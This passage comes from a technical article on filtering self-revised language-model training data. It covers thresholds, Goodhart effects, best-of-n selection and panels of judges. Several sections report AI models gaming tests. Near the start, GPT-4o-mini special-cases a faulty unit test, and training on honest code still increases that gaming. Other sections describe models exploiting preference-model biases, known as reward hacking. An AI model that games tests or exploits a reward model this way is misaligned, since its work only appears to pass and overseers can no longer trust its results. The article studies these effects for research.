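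Baldo and colleagues then used the faults they had found to improve the counselling preference model. They built about 15,000 pairs that ranked a highly scored reply with none of the listed faults above a reply with at least one, and added them to the roughly 30,000 original examples. The retrained preference model was about as accurate on its test set as before (78.6%, compared with 78.5%). When they trained the counselling model against it, benchmark results again rose and then fell, and most of the faults that appeared were new.

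The damage should be smaller in a single round of filtering, where the model cannot adapt to the filter. But a filter retrained on known faults will still have others, and any that affect acceptance will change which revisions are kept. Baldo and colleagues had more success looking for faults as they arose. Every few steps, a language model read a sample of replies, identified bad habits that the preference model seemed to reward, and wrote penalties for them. With this method, the final benchmark result was 3.84. Before training, a developer filtering revisions could likewise have a model compare accepted and rejected revisions and list differences other than quality.

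### Traits that a correct filter lets through

If acceptance does not depend on a trait, the covariance is zero and the trait remains as common in the kept set as it was in the revisions. Even a perfect filter for correctness will therefore pass on traits unrelated to correctness. In self-revision, the model writes its revisions under special instructions, such as a critique or a list of principles, and the developer then trains it on those revisions without the instructions. Whatever the instructions encouraged can become part of the model's ordinary behaviour, even if the developer did not want it.

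An experiment from 2025 tested this with programming problems. Each prompt showed the model some test cases, one of which was wrong, so the model could pass them all only by writing a special case for the faulty test. GPT-4o-mini was told to reason and write solutions that passed the tests, even if that required special-casing, and it gamed the tests in 28% of its solutions. The researchers sampled up to ten solutions per problem, used a model judge to select honest ones, then checked the selection by hand and removed two or three gamed solutions the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest final code.

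Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the instruction kept in the training prompts made the model game new problems of the same kind less often than before fine-tuning. When the instruction was removed from the prompts, fine-tuning made the model game them more often than before, although every solution in the training data was honest.

One possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that has no visible connection to the trait. This is thought to work mainly when both models started from the same base model, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. After training without the instruction, GPT-4o gamed the tests more than it had before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini gamed them less than before, probably because they had gamed the tests often to begin with and the honest examples did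 more to correct them. But all of the models gamed the tests more after training without the instruction than after training with it, so something other than subliminal learning must account for at least part of the effect.

The reasoning that came before the code is the most obvious candidate and also the main objection to calling the data clean. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered building a workaround for the incorrect tests before deciding to start with the correct logic. The filter classified the final code correctly, but someone reading the reasoning could have spotted much of what the filter let through. However, seven of ten randomly sampled examples looked innocent.

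Training on the code alone, or only on examples whose reasoning did not mention tests, would show how much the reasoning contributed, but the researchers reported neither experiment. They studied only this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They doubt that the effect explains why leading models game tests.

Baldo and colleagues' fiction experiment is further evidence that habits can develop in text a filter never scores. Their preference model rated only the finished story, yet the share of reasoning traces naming the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

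When the training examples include reasoning, the filter should therefore judge both the reasoning and the answer, as the gpt-oss-20b pipeline described earlier does. Developers should also consider the side effects of the revision instructions. For instance, an instruction to satisfy a strict grader may produce better revisions but also teach the model to think about graders. To check for this, a developer can fine-tune one copy of the model with the instructions left in the training prompts and another with them removed, then compare their behavior on ordinary prompts.

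## How strict the filter should be

Any filter that scores revisions needs a cut-off. A higher cut-off usually gives cleaner training data but less of it, and the remaining examples tend to be easier and more uniform.

### What a higher threshold changes

In the earlier example, 60% of the 10,000 revisions are better than their originals. Suppose that the scores of good and bad revisions each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, and that good revisions score one standard deviation higher on average. The table gives thresholds in standard deviations above the average score of bad revisions. As before, the developer trains on the original when the filter rejects its revision.

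| Threshold | Revisions kept | Precision | Net gain | Net gain if bad revisions do triple harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8,365 | 67% | 0.28 | −0.27 |
| 0.1 | 6,736 | 73% | 0.31 | −0.06 |
| 1.2 | 2,985 | 85% | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 2.5 | 426 | 94% | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The net gain is highest when the expected benefit of a revision right at the threshold equals its expected harm. If a bad revision does as much harm as a good one does good, a revision at the threshold should have a 50% chance of being good, which puts the threshold at about 0.1. If a bad revision does three times as much harm, that chance should be 75%, and the threshold rises to about 1.2. Precision keeps rising beyond both points, so a developer who tunes the filter for precision alone will make it too strict.

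When every prompt has the same threshold, raising it also removes hard prompts faster than easy ones. Suppose half the prompts are hard and revisions of their answers score one standard deviation lower on average. A threshold midway between the two averages leaves hard prompts with 31% of the kept set. Raising it by one standard deviation cuts their share to 18%, and by two, to about 9%. A stricter threshold also reduces variety. If several kinds of answer are equally good but the filter scores one slightly higher, that kind will dominate among the highest scores.

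### The gain from selecting harder

Let ρ be the correlation between the score and true quality, and let p be the share of revisions that the filter keeps. If both quantities are normally distributed, then

rise in mean quality = ρ · i(p), where i(p) = φ(z) / p

The rise is in standard deviations of quality. The cut-off z is the value that a share p of a standard normal distribution exceeds, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The selection intensity i(p) is how far the average score of the kept revisions is above the overall average, in standard deviations. Revisions that score s standard deviations above average are, on average, ρ·s standard deviations above average in quality, which gives the formula.

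| Share kept | Selection intensity | Rise in quality if ρ = 0.5 | Left from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.40 | 5,000 |
| Top tenth | 1.76 | 0.88 | 1,000 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 1.33 | 100 |

Going from the top tenth to the top hundredth discards nine-tenths of the remaining data and raises average quality by about 0.45 standard deviations. With a better scorer, whose scores had a correlation of 0.76 with quality, the top tenth would be as good on average as the top hundredth is here, and would contain ten times as much data.

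A bias grows by the same rule. If length correlates at 0.3 with the score and has a standard deviation of 100 words, the kept revisions will be 24 words longer than average at the first cut-off, 53 at the second and 80 at the third. These figures come from applying the covariance identity in the previous section to a sharp threshold. Quality and length rise in a fixed ratio, so a stricter filter increases the length bias along with the quality.

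The scores of selected revisions also overstate how good they are. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat the score as true quality plus an independent error. If both are normal, each extra point of score brings on average

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points of quality. This fraction equals ρ², so with a correlation of 0.5, a revision that scores four points higher is on average only one point better. But it is still better. As long as the errors are normal, selecting harder never makes the kept revisions worse.

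### When the highest scores are mistakes

The rule breaks down if the scoring errors have heavy tails, meaning extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose a preference model scores 9,950 of 10,000 revisions perfectly. It gives the other 50 a score ten standard deviations above average, whatever their quality, perhaps because they contain a phrase it overrates. The overall correlation between score and quality is still 0.81, which looks excellent.

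| Share kept | Faulty scores in the kept set | Rise in quality by the formula | Actual rise in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1% | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Top tenth | 5% | 1.43 | 1.69 |
| Top hundredth | 50% | 2.17 | 1.45 |
| Top 1 in 200 | 100% | 2.36 | 0 |

At the strictest cut-off, the filter keeps only revisions that it has scored too highly. This is an extreme case of the Goodhart effect, in which selecting hard on a score weakens its correlation with quality.

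*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of the answers above it back down to the overall average, so in the limit the filter is no better than choosing at random.

Strict filtering can also be worse than random selection. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the score's large errors occur mainly on poor answers, and under extreme selection quality falls to its lowest possible value. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find only a very weak effect when errors are normally distributed, but show that with power-law errors, which have especially heavy tails, the score can become negatively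 correlated with quality. By their calculation, safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995 between score and quality. No preference model comes close, so a developer who selects this strictly has to rely on large errors being rare and not concentrated on poor answers, which an overall correlation does not show.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n answers to each prompt, so it doesn't lose hard prompts, but it also keeps an answer when all n are bad. If scores are normally distributed, the selection intensity is 0.56 for n = 2, 1.03 for n = 4, 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100. The relevant correlation is now the one among answers to the same prompt, which may be lower than the correlation across all the data.

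Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of how far this can go. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a preference model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller preference models on those labels and used them to select. As n grew, the stand-in's rating of the selected answers rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own scores went on rising. They fitted the gain in true reward, R, with the curve

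R = d · (α − β·d), where d = √( log n − (n − 1)/n )

The expression under the root is the KL divergence, which measures how far selection moves the answers from what the model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the preference model, and the gain peaks at d = α / 2β. Gao and colleagues chose this curve from data up to n = 1,000 and used it to predict results up to n = 60,000.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.64 for the best of 4 samples and 0.83 for the best of 10. It peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 147 and drops to 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples, so a developer loses little by stopping well before the peak.

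Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed errors alone cannot explain the fall. They attribute most of it to selection picking answers unlike those the preference model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping. Larger preference models had a smaller β, so their curves fell less steeply.

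Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. A 70-billion-parameter model compared answers in place of people, and smaller models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The smaller models then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak true gain grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the peak by only about 40%.

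Growth is this slow because, in the paper's theoretical model, comparisons give information only about the answers they cover. Selection can therefore do no better than find the best of those answers, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest preference model, a curve in log M fitted almost as well as the paper's formula (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), while one in √M fitted much worse (0.803). More preference data therefore justifies stricter selection, but the extra gain is modest.

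Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that the true reward can change direction at most once as n increases. They describe a rise followed by a fall as inevitable, but their theorem allows four patterns: a steady rise, a steady fall, a rise then a fall, and a fall then a rise. Which one occurs depends on how true quality varies with an answer's percentile in the score ranking. If r(u) is the average true quality at percentile u, from 0 to 1, the expected quality of the best of n is

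∫₀¹ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

and the best n is where the derivative with respect to n is zero. Suppose a scorer ranks answers correctly except for its top 5%, which are worthless. With r(u) = u up to 0.95 and zero above, a random answer is worth 0.45 on average. The best of 4 is worth 0.62, which is the maximum, but the best of 20 is worth only 0.32.

Before any training, a developer can estimate r(u) from a sample of revisions that have both a score and a trustworthy rating. Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer rule, which picks each answer with a probability proportional to e^(λ·score) instead of always taking the top one. With a well-chosen λ, this rule avoided the fall in true reward. When the preference model's scores consistently conflicted with true quality, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the score.

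None of these best-of-n experiments trained a model on the selected answers, and all of them used a preference model in place of people. They are good evidence of what selection does to the data, but they don't account for a model learning less from a smaller or narrower data set.

### Filter bias against sampling noise

The two theoretical studies of linear regression introduced earlier account for that drawback. Each estimates a model from real data, uses it to generate new examples, filters them, and estimates the model again from the examples that pass.

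In the analysis by Yi and colleagues, the filter judges examples by its own, possibly biased, predictions. Leaving out a cross term and a small remainder, the error in one coefficient after one round is

error = v/N + v²/R + b²

in units of the noise variance. N is the number of accepted examples and R measures how much real data the starting model had for that coefficient, so the starting error is 1/R. The factor v, between 0 and 1, is the share of random variation that survives the filter, and b is the bias that the filter passes on. With no filter, v = 1 and b = 0.

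| With R = 100, N = 800 and, for the filters, v = 0.5 | Error |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0100 |
| Trained on everything | 0.0113 |
| Unbiased filter | 0.0031 |
| Filter with b = 0.05 | 0.0056 |
| Filter with b = 0.10 | 0.0131 |

A stricter filter lowers v, but it also pulls the estimate closer to the value the filter favours, so any bias in the filter has more effect. Stricter is better if the filter is unbiased and the developer generates enough examples to keep N up. If the filter is badly biased, filtering is worse than either training on everything or not training at all.

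Yi and colleagues also trained an image model on images of handwritten digits that it had generated, keeping the 10% that a second model scored as most realistic. They applied the cut-off to each digit separately so that the digits that were easy to generate wouldn't dominate. Doing the same in a revision pipeline would keep hard prompts from being underrepresented in the training data.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, by Sheen and Zhou, assumes a filter that knows the truth and accepts any answer within a distance δ of it. Strictness therefore cannot add bias, but it still has costs. The starting model has d coefficients estimated from n real examples. It generates m answers with random noise of size σ, which plays the role of sampling temperature (the setting that controls how varied a language model's answers are). Up to constant factors, training on everything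 gives an error of

d/n + d·σ²/m

The first term is the starting model's own error, so unfiltered training never improves on it. If the threshold is well below σ, σ exceeds the typical error of the model's predictions, and training updates every coefficient, the error becomes

(d/n)·(δ/σ)⁴ + d·δ·σ/m

Halving the threshold cuts the inherited error to a sixteenth and halves the noise term. In this setting, a stricter filter is always better, as long as enough examples pass it.

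The result changes if training updates only some of the coefficients, as when developers fine-tune a small part of a large model. The frozen coefficients leave errors that the others cannot correct. Tightening the threshold does not shrink those errors, but it leaves fewer examples to average them out. Total error therefore first falls and then rises as the threshold tightens, and the two competing noise terms balance when δ is about √(k/n), where k is the number of frozen coefficients. With 10 of 20 coefficients frozen and 2,000 real examples, δ is about 0.07, while the starting model's typical error is about 0.1.

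Filtering doesn't help if the model's answers hardly vary. When σ is smaller than δ, and δ is smaller than the starting model's typical error, the filter mostly accepts questions the model already answers well. The inherited error stays about the same size while the noise term grows, so training on the unfiltered data would be slightly better. A model that writes nearly the same revision every time could have this problem too.

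Sheen and Zhou also tested 11 thresholds on real data, using a linear model that predicts how similar people will rate two sentences on a scale from 0 to 5. Test error was lowest at an intermediate threshold, whether training updated all the coefficients or half of them. The theory does not predict this when training updates all of them, and Sheen and Zhou suggest that noise in the human ratings may have contributed. When they held the number of accepted examples at 3,048, a tight threshold gave the lowest error. Much of the harm from strict filtering in this task therefore seems to come from having fewer examples, which a developer can make up for by generating more.

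### Experiments that varied the cut-off

The clearest test with a language model's own output comes from Zhang, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus*. Their models wrote many programs for each problem, without access to the correct outputs. The researchers ran the programs on test inputs, grouped those that behaved identically and computed the entropy of the groups,

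H = −Σⱼ qⱼ · log qⱼ

where qⱼ is the share of programs in group j. H is zero if all the programs behave alike and large if they all behave differently, which usually means the problem is too hard for the model. The filter kept problems whose entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was above zero but below a threshold. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of programs, favouring the one that agreed more with the rest.

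DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B barely improved when trained with a threshold of 1.0, which kept nearly all the data. It did best at 0.3 and got worse as the threshold fell further to 0.1. Between 1.0 and 0.1, the share of pairs with a correct winner and an incorrect loser rose from about 15% to over 60%, but the number of such pairs fell. Because the data kept getting cleaner below 0.3, a developer who looked only at data quality would have set the threshold too low.

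This filter drops whole problems instead of individual answers, and the training also uses the losing programs, so the best value will not carry over to a revision pipeline. The sweep also covered only one model. But a good cut-off can matter. In the main comparison, the model trained on filtered data solved 63.3% of problems on average, compared with 61.0% for one trained without the filter, even though the filtered set had 6,372 examples and the unfiltered one had more than 40,000.

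Less closely related experiments found a similar pattern. *GRAM-R²* (2025) trained a preference model on its own labels, keeping the most confident 300,000, 500,000 or 700,000 in each round, and the middle amount worked best on both benchmarks. *RAR²* (2026) suggests that a strict filter can hurt even when it leaves most of the data in place. It filtered the grading checklists used as rewards in reinforcement learning, and its strictest setting removed between 12% and 26% of them, depending on the benchmark. The resulting model did worse on every benchmark than one trained with no filter.

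The best filter also depends on how closely the test resembles the training data. In *SPARQ* (2025), a study of machine-written mathematics problems, filtering for quality helped on problems like those in training, while filtering for variety helped on unfamiliar ones. Filtering for both worked best overall. A developer who tests only on familiar prompts will therefore tend to choose a cut-off that is too strict.

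### Choosing the cut-off by experiment

Theory narrows the range of sensible cut-offs, but the best one depends on the model, the task and the scorer's errors, so the developer has to find it by training at several. The revisions need scoring only once, because the same scores work for every cut-off. Reading the highest-scoring revisions before any training is worthwhile. If many are poor or oddly alike, the scorer probably has heavy-tailed errors, and the developer should first fix the scorer or remove those revisions.

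A reasonable sweep might train on all the revisions, then on the top half, quarter, tenth and thirtieth. Each run should start from the same model and treat rejected prompts in the same way. For at least one of the stricter cut-offs, the developer should also train on a random subset of equal size. If the random subset also gives poor results, the data set is too small, and generating more revisions may help more than lowering the threshold. If the random subset does better than the selected one, the problem is the scorer. Repeating a few runs with different random seeds shows how large a difference chance alone could produce.

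The developer should judge the trained models by a measure that was not used in the filtering. A preference model used as the filter will usually give higher scores to the model trained on the revisions it ranked highest, whether or not that model is better. For code, the measure could be a separate set of tests, and for writing it could be blind comparisons by people. The developer should test on new prompts and report results separately for hard and unfamiliar ones, because an average can hide the damage a strict filter does on those prompts.

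If the best of several runs is picked by its result, that result will somewhat overstate how well the run performs. Zhang, Cheng and Hu avoided this problem by choosing the threshold for their main results on a separate validation set. If several thresholds perform about equally well, the loosest is usually safest, because it preserves more variety and relies less on the scorer's most extreme judgements.

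## Combining several judges

A stricter cut-off relies more heavily on one judge's highest scores, which may be mistakes. Adding judges can also produce cleaner data, because the others may reject a bad revision that one judge accepts.

### Rules for combining

Suppose three preference models each score a revision and its original. The revision scores 1.2 and 0.9 higher than the original under two of the models, but 0.6 lower under the third. A developer could combine these gaps in several ways.

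| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | Keep |
| Minimum | −0.60 | Reject |
| Mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 0.5 | 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.19 | Keep |
| Majority vote | 2 of 3 above zero | Keep |
| Unanimity | 2 of 3 above zero | Reject |

The penalty in the third row lowers the score when the models disagree. With λ = 1, the result would be −0.12 and the filter would reject the revision. If the cut-off is zero, taking the minimum is the same as requiring unanimity, and taking the median of an odd number of scores is the same as a majority vote.

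All of these rules except the two votes need scores on comparable scales. A model whose gaps are typically twice as large as another's has twice the influence on the mean, so the developer should first divide each model's gaps by their standard deviation on a sample. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) point out that the minimum or median of raw scores is meaningless, because Bradley-Terry training does not fix a model's overall level of scores for a prompt. Subtracting the original's score from the revision's solves this problem.

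### Three independent judges

The filter in the earlier worked example keeps 90% of good revisions and 30% of bad ones. Suppose a developer has three judges like this, and their errors are independent. At least two of them accept a good revision with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972, and a bad one with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. All three accept a good revision with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and a bad one with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. For 10,000 revisions, 60% of them good, this gives:

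| Rule | Good kept | Bad kept | Precision | Net gain | Net gain if bad revisions do triple harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5,400 | 1,200 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Majority of three | 5,832 | 864 | 87% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Unanimity of three | 4,374 | 108 | 98% | 0.43 | 0.41 |

A majority vote keeps more good revisions and fewer bad ones than a single judge does. Requiring a unanimous vote removes nearly all the bad revisions but rejects 1,626 good ones, compared with 168 for the majority vote.

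Majority vote and unanimity differ only on revisions that two judges accept and one rejects. There are 2,214 of these, and 66% are good. If a bad revision does as much harm as a good one does benefit, the break-even point is 50%, so majority vote is the better rule. If a bad revision does three times as much harm, the break-even point rises to 75% and unanimity is better.

The developer can reduce the number of calls by calling the judges one at a time. With a majority vote among three judges, the third is needed only when the first two disagree, which reduces the average from 3 calls per revision to about 2.3. If the vote must be unanimous, the developer can stop at the first rejection.

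### Correlated errors

Real judges often make the same mistakes. Let σ² be the variance of one judge's scoring error and r the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The mean of k judges then has an error variance of

(1/k²) · [ k·σ² + k(k − 1)·r·σ² ] = σ² · ( r + (1 − r)/k )

The k·σ² term in the square brackets comes from the judges' individual variances, and the rest comes from correlations between their errors. Averaging five judges cuts the variance to a fifth of a single judge's variance when r = 0, but only to 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of it when r = 0.6. Adding more judges cannot bring that figure below 0.6, because averaging does not remove the errors they share.

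By the same formula, a panel of k judges with correlation r does as well as k / (1 + (k − 1)·r) independent judges. Five judges with r = 0.6 do as well as about 1.5 independent ones, and no panel with that correlation does better than 1/r independent judges, or about 1.7.

Correlation also weakens voting. Suppose the three judges in the example all give the same verdict on a random 60% of revisions and decide independently on the rest, which again gives a correlation of 0.6. A majority vote then keeps 92.9% of good revisions and 26.6% of bad ones, for a precision of 84%. Requiring unanimity keeps 83.2% of good revisions and 19.1% of bad ones. That lets through 763 bad revisions, compared with 108 if the judges were fully independent.

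### How correlated are model judges?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

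Many of these sentences also divided the human annotators, so some of the errors are debatable. But on pairs of answers from RewardBench, the nine judges were still worth only 2.0 independent votes. Much larger panels do not help either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 judges on similar sentence tasks and found that they were worth about two independent votes by the same measure.

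Better judges can have more strongly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels on 400 pairs from RewardBench's successor.

| Panel | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
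| Six leading models and the five open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

A panel with more independent evidence is not always more accurate. The mixed panel of strong and weak judges had the most independent evidence, but the three strong judges alone were more accurate. On a set of safety comparisons, where the strong judges had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0% for the strong judges.

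Choosing judges from different developers sometimes makes their errors less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them across 21 combinations of model and prompt. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found higher correlations between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. But in Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

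### Ensembles of preference models

Early work on combining preference models aimed to stop the decline in true quality that Gao and colleagues had found under hard selection. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated that experiment with five small preference models instead of one, again using a larger preference model in place of people. The five models were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds, which set the scoring layer's starting values and the order of the data. In one version, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

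When choosing the best of up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised final true quality over the average single model by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. Taking the minimum score or penalising disagreement prevented the decline in true quality both with and without label noise. Taking the mean did not prevent it when labels were noisy, because one model's large error can raise the mean. The gains from ensembles added to those from larger preference models or more training data.

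This was a favourable test, because randomly reversed labels contain no consistent bias for all five models to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. At each of three sizes, they pre-trained five models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. This produced 25 preference models for each size and task, with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two models with different pre-training seeds ranked a different answer first more than half the time.

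They then compared ensembles of five on summaries of Reddit posts. A larger preference model judged how often the selected summary beat one written without selection:

- A single preference model won 85.3% of comparisons on average.
- Five models with the same pre-training but different fine-tuning won 87.3%.
- Five models with different pre-training won 90%.

Differences in pre-training probably help more because fine-tuning determines a model's scores only for texts like those in the comparisons. On unfamiliar texts, the scores depend more on pre-training, so models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model tend to make the same mistakes. In the experiment, preference models that shared their pre-training with the model that selected the answers also overrated them, while models with different pre-training scored them much lower.

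All of these models still learned from the same comparisons and picked up the same biases. Eisenstein and colleagues used the ensembles in reinforcement learning, which exploits such biases more than a single round of filtering does. About 50% of a chat model's answers came to contain lists, compared with only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length in one task, but became shorter and left out numbers in another that rewarded factual accuracy. Penalising disagreement between the preference models cannot prevent this, because they agree.

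In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that an error shared by all the judges cannot be detected from their scores alone. If every judge overrates a confident tone by one point, the scores are the same as if confident answers really were one point better. Only outside evidence, such as results from an exact verifier, can distinguish the two cases.

In one test, five preference models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging their scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, while taking the minimum, penalizing disagreement and two more elaborate rules did so for between 9.2% and 10.8%. Chance could explain all of these differences. The model that wrote the answers was weak and only 3% of them were correct, so the test could have missed a modest advantage. But Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the mean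 was usually the best rule or close to it, which makes it a sensible default.

### Weighting judges by accuracy

A plain mean gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, introduced a method called Weaver that estimates each judge's accuracy with very few labels. It converts every score into a vote to accept or reject and discards the least useful judges. It then uses the rates at which judges accept the same answers. If g is the share of good answers and judges i and j make independent errors, then

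P(i accepts) = g·tᵢ + (1 − g)·fᵢ

P(i and j both accept) = g·tᵢ·tⱼ + (1 − g)·fᵢ·fⱼ

The votes give the left-hand sides of the equations, and a small labelled sample gives g. With three or more judges, there are at least as many equations as unknown rates, so the method can estimate every t and f. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is good by t / f, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − t) / (1 − f). A judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 triples the odds by accepting and divides them by seven by rejecting. A weak judge with t = 0.6 and f = 0.5 multiplies them by only 1.2 when it accepts and by 0.8 when it rejects.

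Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four mathematics and knowledge benchmarks, then used 33 preference models and model judges to choose one answer per question.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Mean of the ten preference models ranked highest on RewardBench | 69.1% |
| The highest-ranked preference model alone | 72.7% |
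| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

The mean of ten models did worse than the best-ranked model alone. Weaver also had more judges than the mean did, so its weights do not explain the whole difference. When both used the same judges, Weaver's advantage was 2.4 to 10.1 percentage points.

Kohli tried similar weighting methods on the panel of nine, but the best stable one closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The gain was probably small because Kohli's judges were all about equally good, with error rates between 28% and 36% on the main task, while the accuracy of Weaver's judges differed by up to 37.5 points. Weighting helps when some judges are much worse than others, but it does little about errors the judges share. Weaver's estimates also assume independent errors, so two judges that often agree because of a shared bias may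 look more accurate than they are.

Running 33 judges takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's combined score. The smaller model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the compute needed for judging by more than 99.9%. A developer with many revisions could likewise run the full panel on a sample and train a small model on the panel's scores to filter the rest, although the small model would inherit the panel's biases.

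### Different prompts, verifiers and length rules

Giving one model several prompts is cheaper than using several models. It can protect against a badly worded prompt, as averaging five prompts did for Scheurer and colleagues, but the answers still come from the same model. *SynthAVE* reports that adding a new prompt helped less than adding a new model family. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found only modest gains from varying the prompt or the sampling temperature. Hossain and colleagues found that two prompts for the same model shared more errors than different models did on one data set, but not on another.

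Prompts that cover different principles are more useful because they check for different faults. One prompt might check whether a revision is accurate and another whether it respects the user's privacy. Averaging the two scores would let a high privacy score make up for a false statement, so if every principle is a requirement, it is more natural to accept only revisions that pass every check. This rule quickly becomes strict as checks are added. If each of ten independent checks passes 95% of good revisions, only about 60% of good revisions will pass all ten.

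A preference model and a verifier work better together than two preference models because they tend to fail for different reasons. A confident tone doesn't affect unit test results, and a preference model may give a low score to unreadable code that passes every test. If both judges have t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 and their errors are independent, requiring both to accept gives t = 0.81 and f = 0.09, which multiplies the odds that an accepted revision is good by nine. For code and mathematics, the developer can run the verifier first and use the preference model only to choose among revisions that pass.

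When no verifier exists, a simple rule can target a bias that all the preference models share. To limit length bias, for example, the developer could compare only revisions of similar length, or reject those that grow by more than a set proportion without adding required content. Such a rule needs the same checks as any other correction, because Lamparth and colleagues found that penalising length can make a model more confident and less accurate.

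### The price of unanimity

Requiring more judges to agree shrinks the data quickly. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) describes a filter for machine-written examples in a sentence-comparison task. The filter kept 16,147 examples with one judge, 9,312 with two and 6,438 with three. Accuracy on the task rose from 91.0% to 91.5% and then 92.1%, so the improvement in data quality outweighed the loss of examples. But the single judge was always the same model, and one of the others alone might have done as well as all three together.

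Many of the rejected examples are good. *PADMÉ* (2026), which filtered pairs of AI agents' attempts at tasks, reports that successive filters raised the share of labels that people agreed with from 73.3% to 84.6%. But people also agreed with the labels on 14 of the 36 pairs that the first judge had rejected. Good revisions lost in this way are unlikely to be a random sample, because judges tend to disagree about difficult or unusual answers. Requiring unanimity therefore favours easy prompts and conventional writing, as a high threshold does.

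### One better judge or several

A panel should at least beat its best member, but many do not. Kohli's panel was 0.2 points better than its best judge on one data set and 2.5 to 6.5 points worse on the other three. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every panel of three from its five best small judges, and the best panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which had models answer questions rather than judge answers, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone reached 90.5%. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

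A panel does sometimes beat its best member. *SynthAVE*'s panel beat all of its members, and *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites a study in which three pooled models agreed with expert marks noticeably better than the best of the three did alone. A panel is also safer if the developer has no labelled data to identify the best judge. Kohli's panel was about 4.5 points more accurate than its average member on the main data set, so a developer choosing a single judge at random would probably have done worse.

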